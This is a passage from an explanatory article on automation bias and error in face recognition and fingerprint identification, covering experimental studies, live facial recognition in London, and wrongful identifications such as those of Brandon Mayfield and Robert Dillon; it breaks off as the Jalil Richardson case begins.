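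The researchers recruited 156 adults in the United States online and told them that the study compared two face recognition programs. They excluded seven who guessed its real purpose, leaving 149 participants. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance image from a real investigation with three candidates and rated, from 1 to 7, how similar each candidate was to the person in the image. They then chose the perpetrator or answered "none of them". The candidates were similar-looking and presumably innocent people whose pictures the researchers had found online, so choosing any of them was a mistake.

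In the score task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the biographical task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and a third had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers randomly assigned the scores and details to the faces. The last column of the table includes only people who chose a candidate, 110 in the score task and 84 in the biographical task.

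| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated the candidate with the highest score a full point more similar than the one with the lowest, but chose all three candidates about equally often. With 110 choices, the margin of error on the difference between two candidates is about 15 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on choices. The effect of the scores on the ratings also can't be separated from the effect of list order, because the candidate with a score of 98 was always listed first and the one with 84 was always listed last.

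Stewart and Kukucka report in their abstract that scores changed the ratings, but they leave out that scores did not change the choices. They also write in their discussion that automation bias impeded identification. A reader could easily conclude that high scores led people to pick the wrong person, which the choices do not show.

The supposed criminal record affected which candidate participants chose. Of the 84 who chose somebody, 43 picked the candidate with past convictions, about twice as many as picked either of the others. The record's effect on perceived similarity was less certain. Participants rated that candidate more similar than the Coast Guard veteran, but the overall difference among the three ratings was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

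Some of the effect on choices may have arisen because participants were asked who had committed the crime. Someone who cannot tell from the faces might reasonably suspect a repeat robber before a veteran. But a reviewer has to judge whether two images show the same person, and a past conviction has no bearing on that. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2009 experiment in which background information did alter perceived resemblance. Mock investigators thought a suspect looked more like a composite of the perpetrator when they believed that two eyewitnesses had implicated him. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) also concludes that background information can influence decisions about faces.

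The results don't establish that criminal records influence people more than scores do, because the faces were all White in the score task and all Black in the biographical task. Since 69% of the participants were White and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, the participants may have relied more on other information in the biographical task. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does.

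None of the lists included the perpetrator, so the experiment could not show whether accurate scores would have helped people find the right person. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that participants judged only one list of each kind and had no chance to learn how reliable the system was. Many participants were also inattentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a check of six statements about what they had seen, and the researchers kept the others in the analysis. Inattention may explain why 22 people accused the man who was in prison at the time, since they may have noticed the word "prison" but not the date.

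Other features of the experiment may have made the bias smaller than it would be in practice. The candidates did not look much like the probes, whereas a search of a large gallery returns closer look-alikes, and people rely more on outside information when a comparison is difficult. The participants were untrained, but Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

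### Why a list of suspects hides wrong choices

In a police lineup, one suspect appears among several fillers, people the police know are innocent. If a witness picks a filler, the police know the witness was wrong. But everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so whichever candidate the reviewer picks becomes a lead, and the agency can't tell from the choice alone whether it is correct.

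Fillers also draw mistakes away from innocent suspects. Suppose 1,000 lineups each contain one innocent suspect and five fillers, and viewers choose someone in 200 of them. If all six people are equally plausible, about 167 of these choices fall on fillers and 33 on suspects. The police know that the 167 filler choices are mistakes, and can divide that number by five to estimate how many innocent suspects were chosen.

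Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, applied this idea to video evidence. Participants compared a still from a crime video with either a single suspect or a lineup of one suspect and five fillers. Unlike eyewitnesses, they did not have to remember a face, because the still remained available.

Yuen also recalculated the results of earlier experiments in which people compared a face with ten others. In one, they found the right person in 72% of trials when that person was present and chose a stranger in 26% of trials when the person was absent. If all ten people are suspects and the perpetrator is present half the time, about 73% of the identifications are correct:

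0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.26) ≈ 0.73

If only one of the ten is a suspect and the wrong choices are spread evenly across all ten, an innocent suspect is chosen in 2.6% of the trials without the perpetrator. About 97% of suspect identifications are then correct. Most of the viewers' mistakes now fall on people the police know to be innocent, although the viewers are no better at telling faces apart.

Fingerprint lineups work similarly. Yuen describes a 2018 experiment by Quigley-McBride and Wells in which fillers reduced false identifications of the suspect's print. The reduction came from participants choosing a filler's print in place of the suspect's, not from rejecting non-matching prints more often. Participants also made slightly fewer correct identifications, since a filler can draw choices away from a true match.

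In Yuen's experiment, the lineup improved the accuracy of suspect identifications only on the assumption that an innocent suspect was no more likely to be chosen than a filler. A face search makes that assumption doubtful, because an innocent suspect comes from the top of a list ranked by resemblance to the perpetrator. If half of the 200 wrong choices in the earlier example were of the innocent suspect, there would be 100 false identifications. The police would see the 100 choices of fillers, divide by five and estimate only 20 false identifications.

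Argueta and colleagues built lineups in which the innocent suspect was the top result of a search, while the fillers ranked 21st to 25th in a gallery of 5,000 images. As the gallery that supplied the suspect grew from 500 to 24,000 images, participants made more wrong identifications and were more confident in them.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include people known to be innocent, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. But if the real candidates are the closest matches among millions of photographs, these added people would have to come from a search of a comparably large collection to be equally plausible.

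## Rare mismatches, time pressure and live alerts

In many of the experiments described so far, about half the trials showed participants two different people. A passport officer, by contrast, may go for weeks without meeting a traveller who is using someone else's passport. People more often miss things they seldom encounter, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. Researchers have found it with faces and with weapons in X-rayed luggage.

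### Why people miss rare impostors

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, varied how often the two faces in a pair belonged to different people. Participants missed about 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

Signal detection theory predicts a shift in this direction. A viewer who accepts 25% of impostors and wrongly rejects 25% of genuine travellers when the two are equally common has a d′ of about 1.35 and a neutral criterion. If only a tenth of travellers are impostors and both errors are equally serious, the optimal criterion is −1.6. With that criterion, the viewer accepts 83% of impostors but gives more correct answers overall than with any other. Papesh and Goldinger's participants shifted much less than that.

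When one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, a viewer makes the fewest errors by accepting almost everyone. But a border agency also has to weigh harm, and missing an impostor can do far more harm than delaying a genuine traveller. If it did about a thousand times more harm, the best criterion would return to zero. The viewer would then catch 75% of impostors but also stop 250 of every thousand genuine travellers. A busy border could hardly operate with that many stops, so its officers have a strong incentive to accept doubtful faces.

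*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reviews earlier attempts to undo the shift by giving people more time to reconsider, warning them about errors or showing them bursts of frequent mismatches. None removed the bias towards accepting fake IDs.

Weatherford and colleagues also tested whether professional experience protects people. In their second experiment, 704 people compared a video of a person turning their head with a passport photograph. Some participants checked IDs in bars, others worked as border officers, police officers or security guards, and the rest had no such job. The criterion moved towards "same" when mismatches were rare and towards "different" when they were common. Participants also told faces apart best when matches and mismatches were equally common. The professionals followed the same pattern as everyone else, and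 a third experiment with 1,462 people gave no sign that training or years of service helped. However, the participants reported their own occupations to an online survey company and were not doing the task at work.

Researchers disagree about how far the shift reduces accuracy. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference in accuracy between rare and common mismatches. They point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each answer whether it was right, while those two studies did not. Such feedback could strengthen the effect by teaching people how seldom mismatches occur. But mismatches are much more common in the laboratory than at a real checkpoint. *You shall not pass* found the effect even when a fifth of the pairs were mismatches, and it estimates that fewer than 1% of real passengers present a fake ID. It concludes that experiments probably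 understate the errors in ordinary screening.

The effect also occurs with fingerprints. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) explain in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* that people who mostly see matching prints are more likely to mistake a non-matching pair for a match. In a criminal case, that error can implicate an innocent person.

### Advice from an accurate algorithm

A long run of genuine travellers does not make an algorithm more likely to miss an impostor, so its advice ought to help examiners when impostors are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested this with 110 people living in London. Participants compared 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which were mismatches, and the mix of ethnicities followed the city's census. The researchers told them that about 10% of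 the pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. The algorithm made no mistakes on the pairs in this study.

Each participant judged every pair alone and then again with the algorithm's result. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups. The algorithm was always right, so participants could have scored 100% by copying it, but nobody scored 100%. Every impostor whom a participant accepted on the second attempt was one that the algorithm had just rejected.

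The group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "same". This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected the answers participants gave before seeing a pair's verdict. Mueller and colleagues regard it as a bias caused by seeing verdicts alone.

Their third experiment suggests a different explanation. Another 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing about any algorithm, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the verdict-only group. The group that saw scores was significantly closer to neutral than these unaided people. The rarity of mismatches may therefore have caused most of the bias, which the scores then reduced. The comparison is imperfect because the unaided people had rated the similarity of every pair before making their decisions, but it still supports the researchers' recommendation to show scores. The experiment could not show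 how people respond when the algorithm accepts an impostor.

Kokje and colleagues compared mismatch rates directly, using an algorithm that sometimes made mistakes. Their 78 participants in Germany judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% and 5% were mismatches. They received no feedback and did not know the rates. Their criterion moved towards "same" in the 10% and 5% blocks, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

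This result is weak evidence that the shift is harmless. The 10% block contained four mismatches and the 5% block only two, and each block used different faces. The published statistical model implies that a typical participant judged a typical mismatch correctly 87% of the time in the even block, 64% in the 10% block and 87% in the 5% block. If rarity had caused the drop, accuracy would be unlikely to recover when mismatches became even rarer, so the difficulty of a few pairs probably explains much of this pattern.

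### Two, five or ten seconds to decide

Time pressure could make reviewers depend on the algorithm even more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 people in the United States on 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated system's verdict and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

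The accuracy figures for people alone in this table follow from the published averages.

| Viewing time | Correct alone | Correct with the verdict | Answers changed after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The verdict helped most in the two-second condition and more than halved the accuracy gap between that condition and the ten-second one. But participants remained well below the system's accuracy at every speed.

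Hua and colleagues take the larger number of changed answers as a sign of greater reliance. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that people who look for only two seconds make more mistakes and therefore disagree with an accurate system more often. The published averages imply that participants disagreed with the system on roughly 37% of pairs at two seconds and 32% at ten, and switched to its answer in a little under half of the disagreements at both durations. On this estimate, participants given two seconds deferred more often mainly because they disagreed with the system more often.

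The greater danger is that hurried people will accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system's verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five seconds and 31% at ten. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Participants changed their first answer much more often when they were less confident in it. When they had only guessed, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had answered "definitely", they switched 6.7% of the time in both cases. Participants could not look at the faces again to check which answer was right, whereas an officer at a desk usually can.

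Hua and colleagues had run an earlier version with easier faces, which produced the same pattern but no significant effects. They also cite a luggage-screening experiment in which time pressure impaired people working alone but not people with an automated aid. The result resembles theirs, although the task involved objects rather than identity.

Two seconds is much less than a border officer normally has. Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, although officers must do more in that time than check the face. Their study also used an even mix of matches and mismatches, so it doesn't show how a hurried officer performs when expecting almost every traveller to be genuine.

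### From the border to the street

At a border, most travellers are who they claim to be and the gate accepts most of them, which encourages the officer to answer "same person". The dangerous error is letting an impostor through, and it may never be discovered.

In live facial recognition, by contrast, matches are rare because the police are looking for hardly anyone in the crowd. Cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. The software dismisses most faces without any human check and alerts officers when a similarity score passes the threshold. The officers then decide whether to stop the person. A false alert can lead them to confront someone who has done nothing wrong.

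How much officers should trust an alert depends on the share of alerts that are correct, which depends partly on how many wanted people walk past. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system produced only one alert, which was false, so it had an excellent false alert rate but gave officers no correct alerts. A Western Australian trial of the same algorithm scanned more than 900,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, and police made 79 arrests in the first three months.

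### The early London trials

London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 and commissioned an independent study of them from the University of Essex. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, observed six of the trials between June 2018 and February 2019. Davies (2019) reported for ABC News that the system produced 42 matches in those six trials, and that the researchers could say with "absolute confidence" that eight were correct.

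The other 34 matches were not necessarily all wrong, since a match can remain unconfirmed if, for instance, officers lose the person in a crowd. News reports nevertheless turned the result into a claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. The 81% also describes the system's alerts, not the decisions that people made about them. The Met attacked the findings, according to Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019).

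Officers have understandable reasons to act on a doubtful alert. They must decide before the person walks away, and letting a violent suspect go would be a serious failure. A short stop may seem minor by comparison, and it lets them ask for identification. An officer who reasons this way needs little resemblance between the faces to make a stop and relies on the documents to establish who the person is, which works only if the officer is then willing to believe them.

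### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station as he returned from a shift with Street Fathers, a charity that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that officers told Thompson he was a "wanted man". The facial recognition system had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for grievous bodily harm against Thompson himself. The officers tried to take Thompson's fingerprints and released him after about 30 minutes.

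According to Ball, photographs of a passport on Thompson's phone eventually satisfied the officers. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* quotes Thompson as saying that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police". Both accounts could be true if the officers took a long time to accept the evidence against the match.

Brothers often look alike, so this was a difficult case for the software. It should have been easier for the officers, who had Thompson in front of them and could question him. The wrong match seems to have left Thompson to prove that he was not the person on the list.

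Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. They mainly argued that the policy gave the force too much freedom over where to place cameras and whom to include on watchlists, but the court found that the policy contained "adequate and lawful constraints". The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how well officers check alerts. Thompson plans to appeal.

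According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, the Met also paid Thompson to settle his damages claim. In September 2024, after the legal action had begun, the force narrowed its watchlist policy, removing broad categories such as "victims" and "associates". Shorter watchlists should also produce fewer false alerts, just as smaller galleries produce fewer false matches.

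### When most alerts are right

The Met describes its system as a "real-time aid" that helps officers find people on a watchlist, and its recent figures are far better than those from the trials. After the ruling, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, "resulting in just 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest" (Eastern Eye, *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*). That is fewer than one false alert per 250,000 faces. The force also said the technology had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and to more than 1,400 people being charged or cautioned.

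Other reports put the number of faces scanned last year at 4.2 million, with more than 1,100 arrests. The two totals may cover different twelve-month periods. Both imply a very low rate of false alerts per face, but the absence of arrests is a poor measure of harm, since Thompson's stop did not end in an arrest either. The number of the 12 false alerts that led officers to stop somebody would be a better test of the human check, but Rowley's statement does not include it.

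In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed live facial recognition cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026) reports that the system issued 214 alerts at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 and contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests. The other 93 alerts were not necessarily false, because the police identified 86 registered sex offenders, whom they could check for compliance with their restrictions, and arrested only seven of them. If each person caused one alert and the seven are among the 121, the arrests and the 79 offenders who were not arrested account for 200 alerts. The remaining 14 could include false alerts, alerts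 for people whom officers failed to reach and alerts officers decided not to pursue.

An alert now seems much more likely to be right than in the early trials. If last year's 1,100 arrests each began with a correct alert, 12 false alerts would make up only about 1% of the total. That is good for the public, but it means that officers, like passport officers who seldom meet an impostor, now rarely see the mismatches they are supposed to catch.

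Suppose the viewer with a d′ of 1.35 acts as an ideal monitor, aiming only to be right as often as possible. This viewer would accept about 4% of false alerts if eight alerts in 42 were correct, but nearly all of them if 99% of alerts were correct. Real officers probably adjust less to how often alerts are correct, as Papesh and Goldinger's participants did, and many may be better at comparing faces. Even so, a false alert is more likely to convince an officer today than in 2019.

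Frequent false alarms create the opposite problem, because people learn to distrust the system and stop complying with it. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2008 search-and-rescue experiment, which did not involve identifying faces, as evidence that low accuracy can discourage people from relying on an automated aid. In a street deployment, such distrust would protect innocent passers-by but also let more wanted people walk past.

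Officers who stop a person after a live alert can often find out within minutes whether the alert was right, which is an advantage over passport checks and candidate lists. A force could use these results to train its officers. However, an audit by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office found that the Met did not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record how many staff had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

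## How a false match gains further confirmation

Officers who receive a live alert have to act within minutes, while an examiner with a latent print or a detective with a candidate list may have weeks. The extra time allows more checks, but a check can reveal that the suspect is the wrong person only if it is likely to give a different result for an innocent look-alike than for the real offender. In several well-documented cases, colleagues, witnesses and once a court's own expert agreed with a wrong identification, and investigators counted each agreement as new evidence.

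### The fingerprint on the Madrid bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on it to other countries through Interpol. Eight weeks after the bombings, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had not left any of the prints. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) investigated the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

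According to the report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, FBI supervisor Terry Green marked seven minutiae on one of the prints and searched three databases. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people at the time. Green found no match among the candidates from the civil file or the file of suspected terrorists. The criminal file produced a list of 20 candidates, and he concluded that the fourth had left the print. This was Mayfield, whom police had fingerprinted as a teenager after an arrest that never led to a conviction. Green then stopped comparing candidates, which was normal practice at the FBI.

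Green passed over three candidates with higher scores when he identified Mayfield, which suggests that he was not simply deferring to the computer. The OIG also rejected the idea that excessive faith in the search system caused the error. The system did contribute to the error by finding, among millions of people, someone whose print was unusually similar to the one on the bag.

Green showed the comparison to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who said it looked good. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, then verified the identification. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other was concerned about several details that did not match, but thought he might have mentioned this to Green only in passing. FBI policy did not require anyone to record such differences.

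The Spanish police soon expressed surprise at a match to an American, because their other suspects were local Moroccans. On 13 April they reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Their main objection was that the upper left part of the print did not fit his finger. Wieners had noticed the same problem and later said it had given him "heartburn from the get-go". He and Green explained it as a second touch, either by someone else or by a part of Mayfield's finger missing from his recorded prints. Wieners flew to Madrid to present this explanation, and the Spanish examiners agreed to look again. FBI staff left expecting them to agree eventually, but Spanish officials later denied that anyone had accepted the FBI's conclusion.

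Meanwhile, the FBI had put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. By 19 April, agents had found nothing else to link him to the bombing. They had no record of him travelling abroad, and his passport had expired. They still believed the print was his, so they considered whether he had travelled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before somebody took it to Spain.

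News of an American suspect began to leak, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, a person whose testimony matters to a case and who might otherwise disappear. The affidavit described a "100% identification" confirmed by three examiners. When Mayfield's lawyers questioned the identification, the judge ordered an outside examination. The lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, one of three experts the FBI Laboratory had suggested. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

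On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints they had on file. Mayfield left jail on 20 May after two weeks in custody, and the case against him ended four days later. FBI examiners still disagreed about whose print it was. The laboratory first declared the print of no value for identification and did not accept that it was Daoud's until June.

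### Resemblance and reasoning back

Investigators of a false identification often do not know who left the print. In this case they knew it was Daoud, so the OIG could compare his fingerprint with each feature the FBI had used to identify Mayfield. The results appear in the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*.

| Features the FBI used to identify Mayfield | Corresponding features in Daoud's print | Main reason for the mistake |
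|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 15 minutiae on the FBI's chart | Minutiae in roughly the same positions | The two fingers resembled each other |
| The other 5 minutiae | None | Green reasoned back from Mayfield's print |
| Pores, tiny dots and the shapes of ridge edges | None | Examiners took distortions in the image for real detail |

It was remarkable for prints from two different people to have ten minutiae in the same arrangement. The published examples that the OIG found had no more than eight or nine. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight, the number that many American laboratories used as their informal standard. However, the count of ten overstates how alike the fingers were, because the examiners got the type of feature wrong in seven of the ten places, for example by mistaking a fork in a ridge for a ridge ending.

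The clearest evidence of reasoning backward from Mayfield's print comes from the seven minutiae that Green marked before seeing it. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made his markings agree more closely with Mayfield's print. Four of the five original markings had been correct. Green told the OIG that he normally ignored his original markings when he compared prints, so he never had to ask why they had seemed wrong.

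He also added minutiae to the original seven. The five that were missing from Daoud's finger were all additions, and the OIG's consultants found little or no support for them in the mark itself. Some of the features in Mayfield's prints were also unreliable. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but it appeared in only one of Mayfield's recorded prints and was absent from another impression of the same finger made on the same day.

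The OIG concluded that Green began to reason backward from Mayfield's prints only after he had noticed real similarities and taken Mayfield seriously as a candidate. With the invented features, the chart had 15 minutiae instead of 10. The FBI required a supervisor's written approval only for identifications with fewer than 12, so this one did not need it. That approval would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the supervisor would likely have been Wieners.

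The error was avoidable despite the resemblance between the prints. The Spanish examiners also counted seven or eight similarities, but they rejected the match because they could not explain the differences. The FBI's examiners applied a double standard to the finest details, treating a blurred shape as evidence when it matched Mayfield's print and as distortion when it did not.

Ken Smith, a member of an international panel that reviewed the case, gave the OIG some evidence that database searches are especially risky. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications from his 14 years on the board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, and all but one had begun with a computer search. His figures can't be used to calculate the added risk because the share of all identifications that begin with a search is unknown, but they are consistent with the experiments on close non-matches.

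### Whether the other examiners were independent

The panel thought that knowing Green's conclusion had influenced Massey and Wieners during verification, but the OIG did not find enough evidence to say this of Massey. He had waited for the original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies, but he refused to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. Wieners admitted that his high regard for both colleagues had biased him.

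The OIG gave weight to Moses's agreement because he had no colleague or employer to please. His mistake suggests that the prints could mislead an experienced examiner without any pressure from inside the FBI. But he evidently knew what the FBI had concluded, since he later described in a talk how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement may therefore reflect the influence of the earlier result, the difficulty of the comparison, or both.

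Wieners also told the OIG that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The OIG thought this could mean either that first examiners were careful or that verification caught very little. The first explanation is plausible, because if about 0.2% of identifications are wrong, as in the 2011 study of FBI-sponsored comparisons, 3,000 identifications would contain about six mistakes, and even a perfect verifier would seldom object. Still, the absence of objections is hardly evidence that the check worked. The OIG recommended 18 changes, including blind verification.

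Mayfield is a Muslim, and in a child custody dispute he had once represented a man convicted of a terrorism offence. The laboratory knew neither fact when it made the identification, but it had learned both by the time of the Spanish objection. Wieners acknowledged that examiners might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The OIG blamed the failure to reconsider mainly on the resemblance between the prints and on the laboratory's belief in its own infallibility, but concluded that the information about Mayfield had probably contributed.

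An examiner who had not yet taken a position might still have corrected the false match. According to the OIG, the FBI should have learned the full basis of the Spanish objection before defending its result, and then given the prints to such an examiner. Instead, the examiners who had made the identification reviewed it themselves.

### Examiners who reversed their own decisions

Two small experiments from 2006 tested whether information from outside the prints can change an examiner's conclusion. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not know this. They were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly attributed to Mayfield, but that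 they should ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three now decided that the prints came from different people, one could not decide, and one declared a match again.

Four reversals out of five is a striking result, but the study had no comparison group that judged its old pairs again without the story. Some of the examiners might have changed their minds anyway, particularly if the pairs were difficult. The story also pushed them away from an identification, whereas the pressure in Mayfield's case was towards one.

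In the second experiment, *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton had six examiners each judge eight pairs from their own past cases, half of which they had originally called matches. Some pairs came with ordinary case information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions with this information and 2 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

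The two experiments show that experienced examiners sometimes contradict themselves about the same prints, but they are too small to show how often case information is the reason. The larger experiment by Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had a similar result, with a supposed criminal record changing whom people picked from a list of faces, but its participants had no training.

### How a face match contaminates a photo lineup

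After a face search, police often ask a witness to confirm the result by choosing from photographs of the suspect and of fillers, who are people known to be innocent. The fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he looks no more like the offender than they do.

A face search removes that protection. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains why in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing the police over his arrest. The algorithm chooses the suspect because he resembles the offender. The police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so they resemble the offender only indirectly. Even an innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the face the witness remembers.

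The effect on the evidence can be large. How much a witness's choice should strengthen the case depends on how often witnesses pick guilty suspects compared with innocent ones:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (share of guilty suspects picked ÷ share of innocent suspects picked)

Suppose that witnesses identify 60% of guilty suspects and 6% of innocent suspects found through ordinary police work. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If a face search supplied the suspects instead, and witnesses identify 30% of the innocent ones because they look like the culprit, an identification only doubles the odds.

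| Suspects in 100 lineups | Correct choices of the suspect | Wrong choices, ordinary suspects | Wrong choices, look-alikes | Share of choices that are correct, ordinary suspects | Share correct, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 guilty, 50 innocent | 30 | 3 | 15 | 91% | 67% |
| 20 guilty, 80 innocent | 12 | 4.8 | 24 | 71% | 33% |

The percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. In the second row, most of the people witnesses picked after a face search are innocent. A detective who treated those picks like picks from an ordinary lineup would think most of those people were guilty.

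In an experiment by Argueta and colleagues (2026), larger galleries led to more wrong identifications and more confidence in them, which supports this reasoning. A witness's certainty may therefore reflect how good a look-alike the search found.

When a witness chooses the false match, the choice is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the likeness is so close that the witness would pick the suspect as often as the real culprit, the choice adds nothing. But the ACLU goes slightly too far in saying that such a witness merely repeats the algorithm's error. A witness may remember a feature that the camera missed, such as the person's height or eye colour, and can still reject the suspect. A rejection is useful evidence because the witness makes it despite the resemblance.

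A check without fillers has the same weakness. In the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, officers confirmed the match themselves by looking at the face. A viewer who sees only one photograph cannot reveal a guess by picking a filler.

### Robert Dillon

Dillon's complaint gives an unusually detailed account of how this happens, though it contains his lawyers' allegations, not a court's findings. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police went to a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, where a man had twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security video on a computer screen. The ACLU believes these pictures became the probe image, with the man's face turned, partly in shadow and at low resolution.

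A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported on 15 December that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features". Such a score is not a probability. The detective apparently never asked how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. When he phoned that afternoon, Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but the detective said he was convinced.

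On 10 January 2024, police showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew the man as a regular customer. Normally, having seen someone several times makes a witness more reliable. But the manager's familiarity with the man should also have counted against the identification, because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

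Two days later, an analyst found that licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the offence. This was weak evidence of innocence, because he could have used a different vehicle or a road without cameras, but unlike the manager's choice, it did not depend on his face. The ACLU argues that police could have obtained better evidence of the same kind. The man seems to have ordered through a mobile app, which could have led police to an account, and older security video might have shown the regular customer more clearly.

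The detective applied for a warrant more than six months later. His application cited the 93% score and said that the manager had chosen the same man facial recognition had identified. It left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the fact that the suspect was a regular. The judge who signed the warrant therefore saw two identifications that seemed to support each other and none of the evidence against them.

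A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody and paid for his release the next day by borrowing money and pledging his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest, not 69 as the complaint states. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* dates the arrest to 2023, the year of the offence, but the complaint and ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* give August 2024.

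### Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps

The same sheriff's office later arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. On 2 April 2025, somebody bought a stolen car from a man in a Jacksonville supermarket car park. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, a deputy used face recognition to compare Richardson with the seller's image on security video and on a fake Georgia identity card, and the system returned an "85% match".

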